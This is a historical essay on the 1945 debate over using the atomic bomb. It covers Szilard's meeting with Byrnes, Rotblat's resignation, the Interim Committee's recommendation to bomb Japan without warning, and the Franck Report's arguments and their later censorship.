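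Eleanor Roosevelt gave Szilard an appointment for 8 May. He showed the memorandum to Compton, expecting a scolding for going outside official channels, but Compton said, "I hope that you will get the President to read this." Szilard had been back in his office for less than five minutes when Compton's assistant came in and told him that President Roosevelt had died.

### The meeting with Byrnes

Szilard knew many people who could have reached Roosevelt, but nobody who could reach Truman. He reasoned that a project so large must employ somebody from Kansas City, Truman's political base, and within three days he had an appointment at the White House. Matt Connelly, Truman's appointments secretary, read all of the memorandum, agreed that it was serious and said that the president wanted Szilard to see James Byrnes.

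Szilard went to Spartanburg, South Carolina, on 28 May to see Byrnes, who was living there as a private citizen. Walter Bartky, the Met Lab's associate director, and Harold Urey, a chemist from Columbia University, went with him. They guessed that Truman might put Byrnes in charge of uranium work after the war. In fact, Truman intended to make him secretary of state, and Byrnes was already the president's personal representative on the Interim Committee.

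The surviving accounts of the conversation are recollections from more than a decade later. Szilard recorded his on tape around 1960. He remembered warning Byrnes that Russia might soon become an atomic power if the United States used the bomb on Japan. Byrnes replied that, according to Groves, Russia had no uranium. Szilard answered that the Russians had access to some rich ore in Czechoslovakia and almost certainly had low-grade ore at home, which would be good enough for bombs.

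Szilard also argued against revealing the bomb, even by testing it, before the government had a postwar policy. Byrnes replied that the project had cost two billion dollars and Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. He asked how the government would get funds for atomic research without results to show. Szilard saw the point at the time and later agreed with it more strongly, because he concluded that governments make policy only under pressure and that a secret bomb would not have created any pressure.

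Szilard and Byrnes disagreed most sharply about Russian behaviour. Soviet troops had moved into Hungary and Rumania, and Byrnes thought that a display of American military power might make Russia more manageable. Szilard was "completely flabbergasted" by the idea. Byrnes reminded him that he came from Hungary and would not want the Russians to stay there indefinitely. Szilard thought this remark lacked proportion, given the danger of an arms race that might destroy both America and Russia.

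In his 1958 memoir, *All in One Lifetime*, Byrnes recalled Szilard complaining that he and his colleagues knew too little about government policy on the bomb, and asking for scientists to discuss it with the Cabinet, which Byrnes thought undesirable. Szilard's manner and his wish to take part in policymaking made a poor impression on Byrnes. Byrnes's account is compatible with Szilard's, since the memorandum did ask for a Cabinet committee, but Byrnes described an argument more about who should make policy than about Russia.

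Other evidence supports some of what Szilard remembered. Byrnes had warned Roosevelt in March about investigations if the project failed, so he very probably did bring up Congress. Stimson's diary shows that Byrnes was not alone in hoping the bomb would help in dealing with Moscow. But the phrase "more manageable", which the Nuclear Museum uses to describe Byrnes's outlook, seems to come from Szilard, and his versions vary in detail. In *Reminiscences*, he thought as he walked to the station that the world would have been better off if he had been born in America and gone into politics, and Byrnes had been born in Hungary and studied physics. In Byers's account, he said this aloud to Urey and Bartky. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) adds that Byrnes flatly refused to share the memorandum with Truman, which Szilard did not mention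 in his taped account.

Szilard went to Spartanburg to ask Byrnes for delay and a policy, and he had no fallback when Byrnes rejected his view of Russia. Szilard's own memorandum had suggested that American superiority might make Russia more cooperative. His biographer, William Lanouette, therefore simplifies a little in *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding* when he describes their meeting about the bomb as a scientist who wanted to stop against a "politician who couldn't wait to use it". Three days later, Byrnes attended a meeting of the Interim Committee.

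On the way home Szilard saw Oppenheimer in Washington and told him that using the bomb on Japanese cities would be a serious mistake. By Szilard's account, Oppenheimer said that the weapon had no military significance beyond making "a very big bang", but thought it important to tell the Russians beforehand. If the United States did that, he asked, wouldn't the Russians understand? "They'll understand it only too well," Szilard replied. Groves meanwhile summoned Bartky to complain that Szilard had given a secret document to Byrnes, who did not know how to handle one. To calm things down, Compton set up the committee that wrote the Franck Report.

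### Rotblat's resignation

Rotblat had left Los Alamos in December 1944. He had joined the project to deter Hitler from using a German bomb, and he never meant the Allies to use theirs. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his memoir published by the Nuclear Museum, describes a "disagreeable shock" in March 1944, when he was living with James Chadwick, the head of the British team. Groves came to dinner and said, as Rotblat remembered it, that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Russians. Rotblat was unhappy but stayed, because he thought the Germans might still find a shortcut. In an interview in *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he resigned as soon as he learned, in late 1944, that they had abandoned their project.

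Leaving was difficult. Security officers compiled a thick dossier accusing him of spying and of arranging his return to England with a contact in Santa Fe, according to *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of the Pugwash movement. His belongings disappeared on the train journey home.

Rotblat gave his reasons publicly only forty years later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), and he warned readers that he had left out personal matters that may have been important. At the time, he agreed to say that he was leaving out of concern for his wife, who was still in Poland, but he later presented this as a cover story. According to an interview summary from Digital Commonwealth, he left because the bomb would not be ready before the European war ended, which is a slightly different reason from the end of the German project. The dinner remark rests on Rotblat's memory, though Groves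 testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the day he took charge. None of this gives much reason to doubt that Germany's failure mattered to Rotblat, but it may not have been his only motive.

In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail. He is the only known case, but if someone else left for the same reason and was also ordered not to discuss it, there might be no record of why.

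To explain why so few people followed Rotblat, Byers points to the time pressure at Los Alamos. Richard Feynman, who worked there as a young physicist, told the BBC late in life that he had forgotten to think about why he had joined. Rotblat thought some colleagues hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, while others feared for their careers. Most of his colleagues also didn't know he had left in protest, so they had no example to follow.

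The project lost one physicist when he left, and his departure caused no public embarrassment. On 27 March 1945, the Under Secretary of War asked Groves whether anyone was "flinching" from using the bomb. According to a record that Byers quotes, Groves replied that he had heard no such rumours and that backing out would make a complete mess of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would not remove the need to go ahead.

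## How did the Interim Committee reach its recommendation?

On 1 June 1945, four days after Szilard's visit to Byrnes, the Interim Committee recommended that the United States use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. It had spent most of its two days of meetings on other subjects, such as future weapons, Soviet progress and how to organise research after the war. The official notes contain no debate about whether to use the bomb at all.

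### Members and charge

Stimson chaired the committee, with his assistant George Harrison, an insurance executive, as his alternate. Byrnes represented Truman. Ralph Bard, under secretary of the Navy, and William Clayton, an assistant secretary of state, were also members. The other three were Bush, Conant and Karl Compton, a physicist who was president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Arthur Compton's brother. None of these three worked in the project's laboratories. Marshall and Groves were not members but came to several meetings.

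The committee's written charge barely covered the war. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) gives its official function as reporting on "temporary war controls and later publicity" and making recommendations on postwar research, development, controls and legislation. Only the phrase about war controls could include an attack on Japan, and only if one stretches it. Stimson described the committee's job similarly when he opened the meeting on 31 May, listing wartime controls, public announcements, legislation and postwar organisation. The Department of Energy's description of the charge puts the proper wartime use of the weapon first. That fairly describes what made the committee famous, but the written charge is better evidence of why Stimson set it up.

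Groves later said, more cynically, that the committee existed less to give advice than to show Americans and foreign leaders that the War Department had not made the decisions about the bomb alone. He disliked outside interference and had reason to play down a body that might have overruled him. Still, nothing the committee recommended about the attack upset his plans.

Most of the members probably took the bomb's use for granted. Stimson wrote in his 1947 defence of the bombings that the project's entire purpose had been to produce a military weapon, and that nothing else could have justified spending so much time and money on it during a war. Arthur Compton remembered that the bomb's use had seemed "a foregone conclusion" from the beginning.

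### The Scientific Panel

The four physicists on the Scientific Panel were Arthur Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer. Conant had urged Stimson early in May to hear from scientists on the project, because he knew some of them were worried about relations with the Soviet Union. The committee approved the panel on 14 May.

The panel was created before the Chicago protests that some accounts say it was meant to answer. Franck's committee finished its report four weeks after 14 May, and Szilard circulated his petition in July. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, for example, writes that one reason for creating the panel was to appease discontent "exemplified in the Franck Report and the Szilard Petition". This claim is more plausible if it means only that scientists were already uneasy in May, as Conant's concern suggests.

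The panel helped prompt the Franck Report. The Department of Energy explains that Arthur Compton returned to the Met Lab and briefed its scientists on 2 June, and that they then decided to produce a second opinion. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) gives the same order of events.

### Future weapons and the Soviet Union

The panel met the committee for the first time on 31 May, in a session that ran from 10 a.m. to 4.15 p.m. with an hour for lunch. R. Gordon Arneson, the committee's secretary, took the official notes, which Burr reproduces. Stimson began by telling the scientists to speak freely on any part of the subject. He said that he and Marshall saw the project as a change in man's relationship to the universe and not simply as a weapon. He feared that it might become "a Frankenstein which would eat us up", though he also hoped it could help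 to secure peace. (The museum dates these remarks to the committee's first meeting, on 9 May, but it also quotes Oppenheimer and Lawrence from the same discussion, and neither was there on 9 May.)

Arthur Compton then described how the weapons would develop. The bombs under construction were the first stage. The second stage would use larger quantities of material from improved reactors, and he estimated that proving this worked would take a year and a half from January 1946. Conant asked about a third stage, the hydrogen bomb, in which a fission bomb would only be the detonator. Oppenheimer thought this stage would take at least three years.

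He also estimated the explosive force of each, in tons of TNT:

| Stage | Estimated force |
|---|---|
| Bombs under construction | 2,000 to 20,000 |
| Second stage | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| Hydrogen bomb | 10 million to 100 million |

Five weeks earlier, *Atomic Fission Bombs* (Groves, 1945) had told Stimson to expect each bomb to have the force of 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT, and ultimately perhaps 100,000. That estimate went only as far as about Oppenheimer's second stage. Before any bomb had been tested, the committee heard that a later kind might be a thousand times more powerful than the first.

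Most of those present took these estimates as a reason to stay ahead, though they could also have been an argument for restraint, since a race to build hydrogen bombs would endanger American cities too. Compton thought a competitor would need about six years to catch up. Lawrence wanted the country to expand its plants and build a large stockpile of bombs and material, and the committee broadly agreed.

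The committee came closest to the issue Bohr had raised when it discussed the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer suggested a cautious version of Bohr's proposal, in which the United States would approach the Russians in general terms, without production details, and say that it hoped to cooperate with them. He thought Americans should not prejudge the Russian attitude.

Marshall gave Oppenheimer some support, saying that most of the accusations Americans and Russians had made against each other had proved unfounded. He was confident that the Russians would not pass the secret to Japan, and he asked whether the United States might invite two prominent Soviet scientists to watch the test in New Mexico. But he also favoured building a coalition of like-minded powers that would oblige Russia to go along with them.

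Byrnes objected that if the Americans told Stalin anything, even in general terms, he would ask to become a partner. He proposed that the United States push ahead with production and research to make sure it stayed ahead, while trying to improve political relations with Russia. According to Arneson, those present generally agreed. Neither Oppenheimer nor Marshall seems to have argued further. Byrnes was speaking as the president's representative, and his proposal let everyone favour better relations without telling Stalin anything.

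### The demonstration over lunch

Arneson's notes include nothing about a demonstration. The idea came up over lunch, when he was not keeping a record, so historians have had to rely on what people remembered.

Lawrence gave the earliest account, in a letter to the physicist Karl Darrow in August 1945, soon after the bombings. He recalled that he had briefly suggested a demonstration in the morning and that Byrnes had asked him about it at lunch. They discussed it for perhaps ten minutes. Oppenheimer could not think of a demonstration spectacular enough to convince the Japanese, and someone argued that the bomb would kill no more people than the fire raids already had.

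Arthur Compton told the story differently in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*. He remembered sitting next to Stimson and asking him whether they could arrange a non-military demonstration that would persuade Japan to surrender. Stimson then put the question to the others at the table. Byrnes wrote in his memoirs that the Japanese might move American prisoners of war into an area named in advance.

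An official summary, *The Interim Committee Report*, credits the suggestion to Lawrence and lists the main objections, which were that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or put prisoners in the area, and that the weapon would lose its shock value. It isn't clear who raised each objection, or whether all of them came up that day. Members discussed the question again in June, and people who later had to defend the bombings may have merged several conversations into one.

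Lawrence and Compton may both be right about who brought up a demonstration, since more than one person at the lunch could have raised it. Lawrence wrote his account within three months, so it is more reliable on details, although he was already answering questions about what the scientists had done. Both men remembered a short, informal conversation that ended in rejection of the idea. Ten minutes at lunch was too little time to establish whether a demonstration could have worked.

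### A war plant and workers' houses

In the afternoon the committee turned to the bomb's likely effect on the Japanese. Someone pointed out that an atomic attack on an arsenal would do about as much damage as a large conventional air raid. Oppenheimer replied that it would look very different. He expected a brilliant light that would rise 10,000 to 20,000 feet, and neutrons that would endanger life for at least two-thirds of a mile. Compton later recalled that Oppenheimer also predicted about 20,000 deaths, assuming people would take shelter, but the attack on Hiroshima killed several times as many.

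After much discussion of possible targets, Stimson concluded that the United States could not give any warning and could not concentrate on a civilian area, but should try to make a profound psychological impression on as many inhabitants as possible. It is hard to impress a great many inhabitants without concentrating on a civilian area, because the attack has to take place where they live. Stimson then agreed with Conant's suggestion that the best target would be a vital war plant with a large workforce, "closely surrounded by workers' houses".

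On 29 May, Marshall, the country's most senior soldier, had suggested a more restrained plan than the one the committee adopted. He told Stimson and John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, that the first target might be a purely military one, such as a large naval installation. If that did not produce results, the Americans could name several manufacturing centres they intended to destroy and warn people to leave them. McCloy's memorandum, which Burr also reproduces, shows that Marshall was worried about the "opprobrium" that might follow an ill-considered use of the weapon. Arneson's notes do not show him making the proposal again on 31 May, when James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, supplied the wording about workers' houses.

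According to Burr, the historian Barton Bernstein calls the choice of target an uneasy endorsement of "terror bombing". The target was partly military and partly civilian, and the houses around the factory would contain men, women and children who were not combatants. Bernstein thinks Stimson and Marshall were torn between an older morality that forbade deliberately killing such people and a newer one that nearly accepted total war. Conant's wording suited people in that position because it named the factory as the target, so the deaths of the families nearby could be treated as a consequence of where they lived.

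The wording made the plan easier to accept without restricting it much. The requirement for a war plant could be read as a real limit, since a committee that wanted only to terrorise civilians would not have needed one. But the Target Committee had already chosen its cities, and nobody removed one from the list because it lacked a suitable factory. The crew that bombed Hiroshima aimed at a bridge near the centre of the city, and the large plants on its outskirts escaped with little damage.

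Conant's phrase may also have misled people who had not been in the room. Wellerstein argues, against most scholars, that Truman sincerely but wrongly believed in July that the target would be "purely" military. Truman wrote this in his journal after talking with Stimson about Kyoto, so the confusion may not have come from the phrase, but a president who heard mainly about a war plant could easily have made that mistake.

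The committee also considered attacking several places at once. Oppenheimer thought this was feasible. Groves opposed it because the Army would learn less than from bombing one place at a time, the assembly crews would have to rush, and the effect would not stand out enough from the regular air raids.

### What the committee asked the scientists

The panel's members had told the committee how powerful the weapons would be, how soon a competitor might catch up and what an explosion would look like. Before they left, Harrison told them that the panel would continue and could send its views at any time. The committee requested one piece of written advice that afternoon, a draft on what kind of organisation should direct and control atomic energy. In July the committee's members were still turning to the panel for this kind of help. *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* (1945) describes a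 memorandum in which Bush and Conant would have asked the panel for a detailed study of future research.

The notes do not show anyone asking the four physicists whether Japan might surrender without the bomb, whether the Allies should change their terms, or whether an attack on a city was justified. Nor did anyone ask them to find out what their colleagues thought. In the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), the panel acknowledged a request to comment on the bomb's first use and did so. But the report is dated 16 June, when Truman already had the committee's recommendation.

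The scientists were partly responsible for how little they said. Stimson had invited them to speak on any part of the subject, and Oppenheimer spoke about Russia. He also took part in the discussion of targets, with no recorded objection to bombing a city. He had helped the Target Committee plan the attack three weeks earlier, so he was unlikely to question it in front of the secretary of war.

The committee allowed the four to tell their colleagues that Stimson had set up a committee on control, organisation, legislation and publicity, and that it had given the four complete freedom to present their views. They could not name its members, and they were to leave the impression that the government was taking an active interest in the project. A scientist in Chicago would not have learned from this that the committee had discussed which part of a Japanese city to bomb. Both the Department of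 Energy and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History write that Compton reported the committee's conclusions at the Met Lab. If he did, he told his colleagues more than the committee had allowed.

Groves also complained that what the notes call "undesirable scientists", people of doubtful discretion and uncertain loyalty, had plagued the project from the start. Arneson listed no names, but Groves had long distrusted Szilard, who had gone to see Byrnes three days before. The committee agreed that it could not dismiss these people until after the bomb had been used, or at the earliest until after the test. It would then remove them, along with other staff the project no longer needed. Dismissals before the test evidently seemed too risky, which suggests that the laboratories had some leverage for a few more weeks. The four physicists were on the invitation list for this meeting, and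 the notes record no protest from them.

### The meeting of 1 June and the report to Truman

The next day the committee heard from four industrialists whose companies had built or supplied the project's plants: Walter Carpenter of DuPont, James White of Tennessee Eastman, George Bucher of Westinghouse and James Rafferty of Union Carbide. Members wanted to know how quickly the Soviet Union could build similar plants. Carpenter thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to copy the plutonium works, even with the basic plans. White doubted that Soviet industry could make equipment precise enough for his company's method of separating uranium. Afterward, the committee believed that the United States was three to ten years ahead.

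The Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested its first bomb in August 1949, a little over four years later. That was within the committee's range and close to Carpenter's figure. The estimates were reasonable, but members drew a comforting conclusion from them. The lead might last only three years, in which case Byrnes's plan to stay ahead would gain very little time.

The panel was not there when the committee turned to the bomb's use. Byrnes proposed the recommendation and the members agreed. They acknowledged that the final choice of target was essentially a military decision, but their "present view" was that the bomb should be used as soon as possible, without prior warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Nobody recorded a dissent, although later that month Bard changed his mind about warning Japan. The committee reaffirmed its position on 21 June, after hearing from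 the panel.

Truman first heard the recommendation from Byrnes, who had proposed it and went straight from the meeting to tell him. On 6 June, Arneson sent Harrison a memorandum listing the committee's decisions, including the type of target and the decision to give no warning. Stimson briefed Truman the same day. He reported that the committee wanted to keep the bomb secret from everyone, including the Soviet Union, until the first attack on Japan. The two men agreed that if the Russians asked about atomic weapons at the coming Allied conference, Truman would stall. Later he might offer technical information in return for concessions.

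Stimson also told the president that most members favoured an international agreement to make all nuclear research public, with inspections. If other countries refused, the United States should go on producing as much bomb material as it could. This resembled Bush and Conant's 1944 proposal, except that Stimson and Truman now saw information as something to trade.

According to Stimson's record, he then told Truman he was uneasy about the fire raids because he did not want the United States to get a reputation for outdoing Hitler in atrocities. He also worried that the Air Force might destroy so many cities that the atomic bomb would have no "fair background" against which to demonstrate its power. Truman laughed and said he understood.

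## What did the Franck Report argue?

Seven scientists at the Met Lab were preparing a case against the kind of attack the Interim Committee had just recommended when Stimson briefed Truman on 6 June. They finished the Franck Report on 11 June. It argued that only an international agreement to control atomic weapons could make the United States safe, and that bombing Japan without warning would make other countries less willing to sign one. Even if no agreement was possible, the report argued, the government had a reason to hold back, because an early attack would start an arms race sooner.

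### The committee and its draft

Arthur Compton briefed his staff on 2 June, and Gosling writes that a flurry of activity followed. James Franck chaired a committee on political and social problems. He was a refugee from Germany who had won a Nobel Prize in physics, and he ran the laboratory's chemistry division. The other members were Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Leo Szilard.

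Rabinowitch wrote the text from a page of notes by Franck, who was less at ease in English. Early drafts dealt almost entirely with the control of atomic energy. Rabinowitch later credited Franck and Szilard with the emphasis on not using the bomb in Japan, in a remark that accompanies Gene Dannen's transcription of the original report.

Sources disagree about how much the seven knew of the Interim Committee's decision. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History writes that Compton reported it to them, but Byers thinks he told senior staff only that the committee existed. The Franck Report fits Byers's version better. It describes a surprise attack as "one possible way" to reveal the bomb, and asks that the country's highest political leaders weigh the question instead of leaving it to the military. Byrnes had proposed such an attack ten days earlier, and the Interim Committee had agreed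 to it. The seven wrote as if the matter was still open, though they may have known about the decision and been tactful.

### Why the United States could not protect itself alone

The Franck Report first considered how the United States might protect itself without other countries' cooperation. It argued that secrecy would fail within a few years. British scientists knew as much as the Americans about the basic science, and French physicists could catch up quickly. Russian scientists had understood the essentials in 1940 and could retrace the American work. After the war, the project's staff would scatter to universities and keep working on related problems. Officials had already accepted most of this, since Stimson had told Truman in April that the American monopoly was practically certain to end.

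The committee also doubted that the United States could monopolize uranium. Western powers controlled the largest known deposits, but not the old mines in Czechoslovakia. Russia was mining radium on its own territory and, because it covered a fifth of the world's land, probably had large uranium reserves. Two weeks earlier, Byrnes had told Szilard the opposite, citing Groves.

The United States would still have superior industry and could build more and bigger bombs than anyone else, but the Franck Report argued that this would not prevent a sudden attack and might even provoke one. A weaker country that feared an American attack would be tempted to strike first. It could hide bombs in every major American city and explode them all at once. The United States would then have to retaliate by air against an enemy whose industry might be spread over a huge territory.

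In hindsight this is the weakest of the three arguments. The United States and the Soviet Union each built thousands of nuclear weapons, and neither attacked the other. Both spent heavily to make sure enough weapons would survive a first strike to punish the attacker, a possibility Franck's committee hardly considered. But nobody can say how much luck helped prevent an attack. *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2020) still rejects the idea that deterrence will keep people safe.

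### Dispersing the cities

If an arms race began, the committee could think of no defence except dispersing essential industries and the populations of the big cities until no target was worth attacking. It supported this with some arithmetic.

The committee expected that in ten years a bomb with 20 kilograms of active material, 6 per cent of which would release its energy, would have the force of 20,000 tons of TNT and destroy about three square miles of a city. A country that set aside ten tons of explosive for a surprise attack could then destroy an area "from 500 square miles upwards". So Americans would be safe if their people and industry were spread out enough that losing any 500 square miles would not cripple the country.

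These figures are inconsistent. Ten metric tons is enough for 500 bombs of 20 kilograms each, and at three square miles a bomb they would destroy 1,500 square miles, three times the committee's threshold. The committee did not show its calculations, but it may have been thinking of the larger bombs it also expected, which could each destroy over ten square miles. If each needed 200 kilograms of material, ten tons would make fifty, enough to destroy 500 square miles or a little more. Larger bombs destroy less area per kilogram of material because the area destroyed grows more slowly than the explosive force. An attacker using the smaller bombs could destroy 500 square miles with less than three and a half tons.

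The mistake makes dispersal harder but does not rule it out. Even 1,500 square miles is only a two-thousandth of the mainland United States, which covers roughly three million. (The original gave the country's area as six million, which a later editor corrected.) The calculation also favours the attacker by assuming that all 500 bombs reach their targets and explode. The main difficulty was moving tens of millions of people and their jobs, which the committee admitted would be staggeringly hard. It added that dispersal would help only while bombs were scarce. It raised the subject mainly to show Stimson what the country would have to do without an agreement.

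### If agreement was possible

The committee was fairly hopeful about an agreement to control atomic weapons. It thought Britain, France and the smaller European countries would be helpless in an atomic war. Russia could survive one, but would still dread losing Moscow, Leningrad and its new industrial cities. Every government therefore had a reason to want an agreement, and only a lack of trust could prevent one. This is why the committee cared so much about how the United States first revealed the bomb.

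The Franck Report argued that using the bomb on Japan without warning would deeply shock Russia and even friendlier countries. The United States would then struggle to persuade others to trust its proposal to abolish a weapon it had secretly built and suddenly used. The report compared the bomb to poison gas, which the United States had stockpiled in large quantities but not used. Polls suggested that the public would disapprove of using gas even if it would shorten the war.

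The committee proposed exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of all the United Nations, which meant the wartime allies at the time. The United States could then say that it had such a weapon, had not used it, and was ready to give it up and help work out a system of supervision.

The committee left open the possibility of using the bomb on Japan afterwards. The United Nations and the American public would have to approve, and the Japanese might first get an ultimatum to surrender or to evacuate a particular area. Other countries would then share the responsibility. *False Dissenters* (American Diplomacy, 2001) is therefore right that the committee never wholly opposed an atomic attack.

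### If agreement was impossible

The Franck Report argued that anyone who thought international control was hopeless should be even more reluctant to use the bomb. An attack would show every other government that the bomb worked and start an all-out arms race. If a race was inevitable, the United States should delay it and use the time to get further ahead.

The Franck Report also gave a technical reason for waiting, apart from any humanitarian considerations. The project had taken about three years to complete a first stage of production, which depended on the rare isotope uranium-235. A second stage would convert common uranium and thorium into bomb material, and could give the country a substantial stockpile in five or six years. Until then, the report argued, it was better for other countries to enter the arms race reluctantly and on the basis of guesswork.

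The Franck Report gave officials reason to reject a surprise attack whether or not they thought international control was possible. But its two arguments led to different policies. The government should demonstrate the bomb to the world if control was possible, and otherwise keep quiet and avoid even a demonstration. Officials who accepted the whole report would still have had to judge whether Stalin would agree to inspection before they could choose between these policies.

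### What an official could reply

An official who wanted to end the war could have objected first that the Franck Report did not estimate how many American lives the bomb might save. Groves had told Stimson in April that the bomb should help win the war more quickly and save American lives. The report said that the harm done abroad might outweigh the saving of American lives, but it did not estimate that harm either. If a demonstration failed to make Japan surrender, the report's only plan was to ask for international approval to use the bomb on Japan. That would have meant asking the Soviet Union, which was still at peace with Japan, for permission to use an American weapon.

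The committee's defenders can answer that the potential loss was far larger. Suppose an agreement would prevent a war in which 20 million people would otherwise die. If a surprise attack reduced the chance of that agreement by one percentage point, the expected loss would be 200,000 lives. The invasion was also not due until November, and Byers thinks there would have been time to try a demonstration first. However, the one percentage point is invented, and nobody in June 1945 had a good way to estimate the real figure. An official who thought a surprise attack would have no effect on Soviet policy, or would improve it, could use the same method to defend the bombing.

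Several officials did think something like that. Burr reports the historian Martin Sherwin's view that Franck's committee and Truman's advisers both expected an attack on Japan to shock the Russians, but disagreed about the effect of that shock. On 6 June, Stimson and Truman discussed a possible atomic partnership with Moscow, for which they wanted Soviet concessions over Poland, Rumania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria. They saw the bomb as bargaining power, and promising to give it up would have seemed to them a waste of that power.

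The Franck Report's argument also has a gap that Bohr's did not have. Bohr wanted the Allies to tell Stalin about the bomb privately, before they had a finished weapon. Franck's committee would have let the Soviet government learn of it along with everyone else, at the demonstration. Killing nobody would have made a better impression than destroying a city, but the Soviets would still have found out that their allies had built the weapon without telling them.

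The case for delay is weaker. The committee had just argued that a larger stockpile would not make the country safe, yet it recommended waiting in order to build one. It could have replied that a longer lead would give Americans more time to disperse their cities, and it did say that a lead would help in later negotiations. The case also depended on other countries not knowing that the bomb worked, or at least not acting on that knowledge. The Soviet Union already had its own programme and spies in the project, though the committee could not have known about the spies.

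The committee raised some of these difficulties in its summary. Information might leak, and other countries would then start their own work anyway and distrust the United States more for having kept its programme secret. Without a demonstration, the public might refuse to pay for further work. Byrnes had made a similar point to Szilard about Congress. The committee answered that Americans would understand keeping the weapon for extreme emergencies, as they did with poison gas, and that the factories would be useful in peacetime. That answer was unlikely to satisfy a politician who expected an investigation into two billion dollars of secret spending.

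### Controlling uranium and thorium

The committee proposed two methods of international control, which governments could use separately or together. The simpler one was to ration uranium ore. Agents of an international control board would live at the mines, and each country would get too little ore to separate bomb material on a large scale. This limit would also prevent countries from developing nuclear power, though they could still make radioactive materials for science, medicine and industry.

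The other method required more trust. Countries could produce as much as they liked, but inspectors would track every pound of uranium. The committee saw that this would become difficult in the second stage, when one pound of material could be used repeatedly to make more from thorium, so inspectors might have to track thorium as well. To stop a country from quickly turning its stocks into bombs, producers might have to dilute the material with other isotopes. The diluted material would still work in power plants, but using it in weapons would first require a purification process, which the committee thought would take two or three years to develop.

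Governments would treat any attempt to obstruct the inspectors as a withdrawal from the agreement. The committee did not discuss what governments would do next, or what would happen to bombs the United States had already made. It said the problem could be solved, but offered its ideas only as preliminary suggestions for statesmen and lawyers to study.

### Delivery in Washington

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, hoping to give it to Stimson. According to the museum, an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, and Franck left the report with one of Stimson's assistants.

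Compton attached a note to the report, complaining that Franck's committee had not mentioned that using the bomb would probably save many lives on balance, or that if nobody used it in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next one. Byers thinks Compton was trying to weaken the report's effect, and bases this partly on his assurance to Stimson that the Scientific Panel would consider it within days. Burr describes Compton more favorably, as having doubts about the recommendations but urging Stimson to study them.

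Compton's first complaint was unfair as he worded it, because the Franck Report had mentioned American lives and argued that other considerations might outweigh them. He could fairly have said that it discussed them too briefly. His second complaint overlooked the proposed demonstration, which was meant to provide that warning. But an explosion in a desert might not make people imagine a burning city, and Szilard himself had argued in January 1944 that the public would not understand the bomb unless it was used in the war.

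Compton then helped to judge the report he had criticised, as a member of the Scientific Panel. On 16 June the panel found no acceptable alternative to military use (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*). The Interim Committee agreed on 21 June, according to OSTI.

The museum says it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report. He probably knew its basic arguments, because Harrison sent him a summary of them on 26 June. Harrison also told him that many scientists, including some who disagreed with Franck, recommended that the United States tell Stalin about the bomb before using it. The Interim Committee had changed its position to support this on 21 June, so the dissenters and the officials briefly agreed on this point.

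Nobody in Washington gave the committee a reply. Rabinowitch remembered feeling that he and his colleagues were "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall".

### The censored text

For years, many readers knew the report only in a censored form. In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the Army to declassify it, as part of a campaign by Chicago scientists for civilian control of atomic energy. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reproduces the list of eight changes that the Manhattan Project required in February. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists printed the censored version in May.

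Some of the changes were technical. The censors removed references to thorium, probably because Groves had been secretly trying to buy up the world's supply. They also lowered the bomb's stated destructive power from a million times that of a German rocket to a thousand times. Wellerstein suspects they did this to hide a hint of the hydrogen bomb.

Other cuts were political. The censors removed a sentence calling the way the United States first revealed the bomb perhaps "fateful", and another warning that a surprise attack might destroy all chance of agreement. Without these sentences, it is harder to see why the committee moved from international control to the question of Japan. The committee had also written that "military tacticians alone" should not make the decision, and the censors replaced those words with a phrase about considerations of military tactics. Wellerstein wonders whether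 the original wording annoyed them.

The censors also inked out one whole sentence and typed over it. Wellerstein read it in 2014 from an original copy in the National Archives. In it, the committee feared that an early attack without warning might make other countries see the United States as "a nascent Germany", though Wellerstein is not completely sure of the word "nascent". The sentence followed the explanation that scientists had built the bomb out of fear of the Nazis, and it had no bearing on security.

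Some differences are not on the censors' list, and Wellerstein could not tell who made them. The passage on the second stage of production, the main technical reason for delay, is missing from the published text. The original had the United States announce at the demonstration that it was ready to renounce the bomb and help work out supervision, but in the published version it would renounce the bomb only if other countries did the same and accepted effective control. An editor also changed the date of the 20,000-ton bomb from "ten years hence" to "at present", which made the committee look better informed than it had been.

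### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast in June 1945 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start | The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima |
| They would need eight or ten years to draw even | In 1955 the Soviet Union tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb, three years after the United States, but it had far fewer weapons |
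| The race would begin by the morning after the first demonstration | The Soviet project had already begun during the war |
| A bomb would reach 20,000 tons of TNT in about ten years | The Nagasaki bomb reached about 21,000 tons within two months |
| The American public might not support a surprise attack | In a Gallup poll in August 1945, 85 per cent approved of the bombings |

The Franck Report's most accurate forecast was also the one that mattered most to its argument, that the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years. Bush and Conant had given the same estimate in 1944, while Compton had told the Interim Committee it would take about six years. But the Franck Report expected Soviet scientists to succeed through their own ability, and they also had stolen designs. Without those designs, Compton's estimate might have been more accurate.

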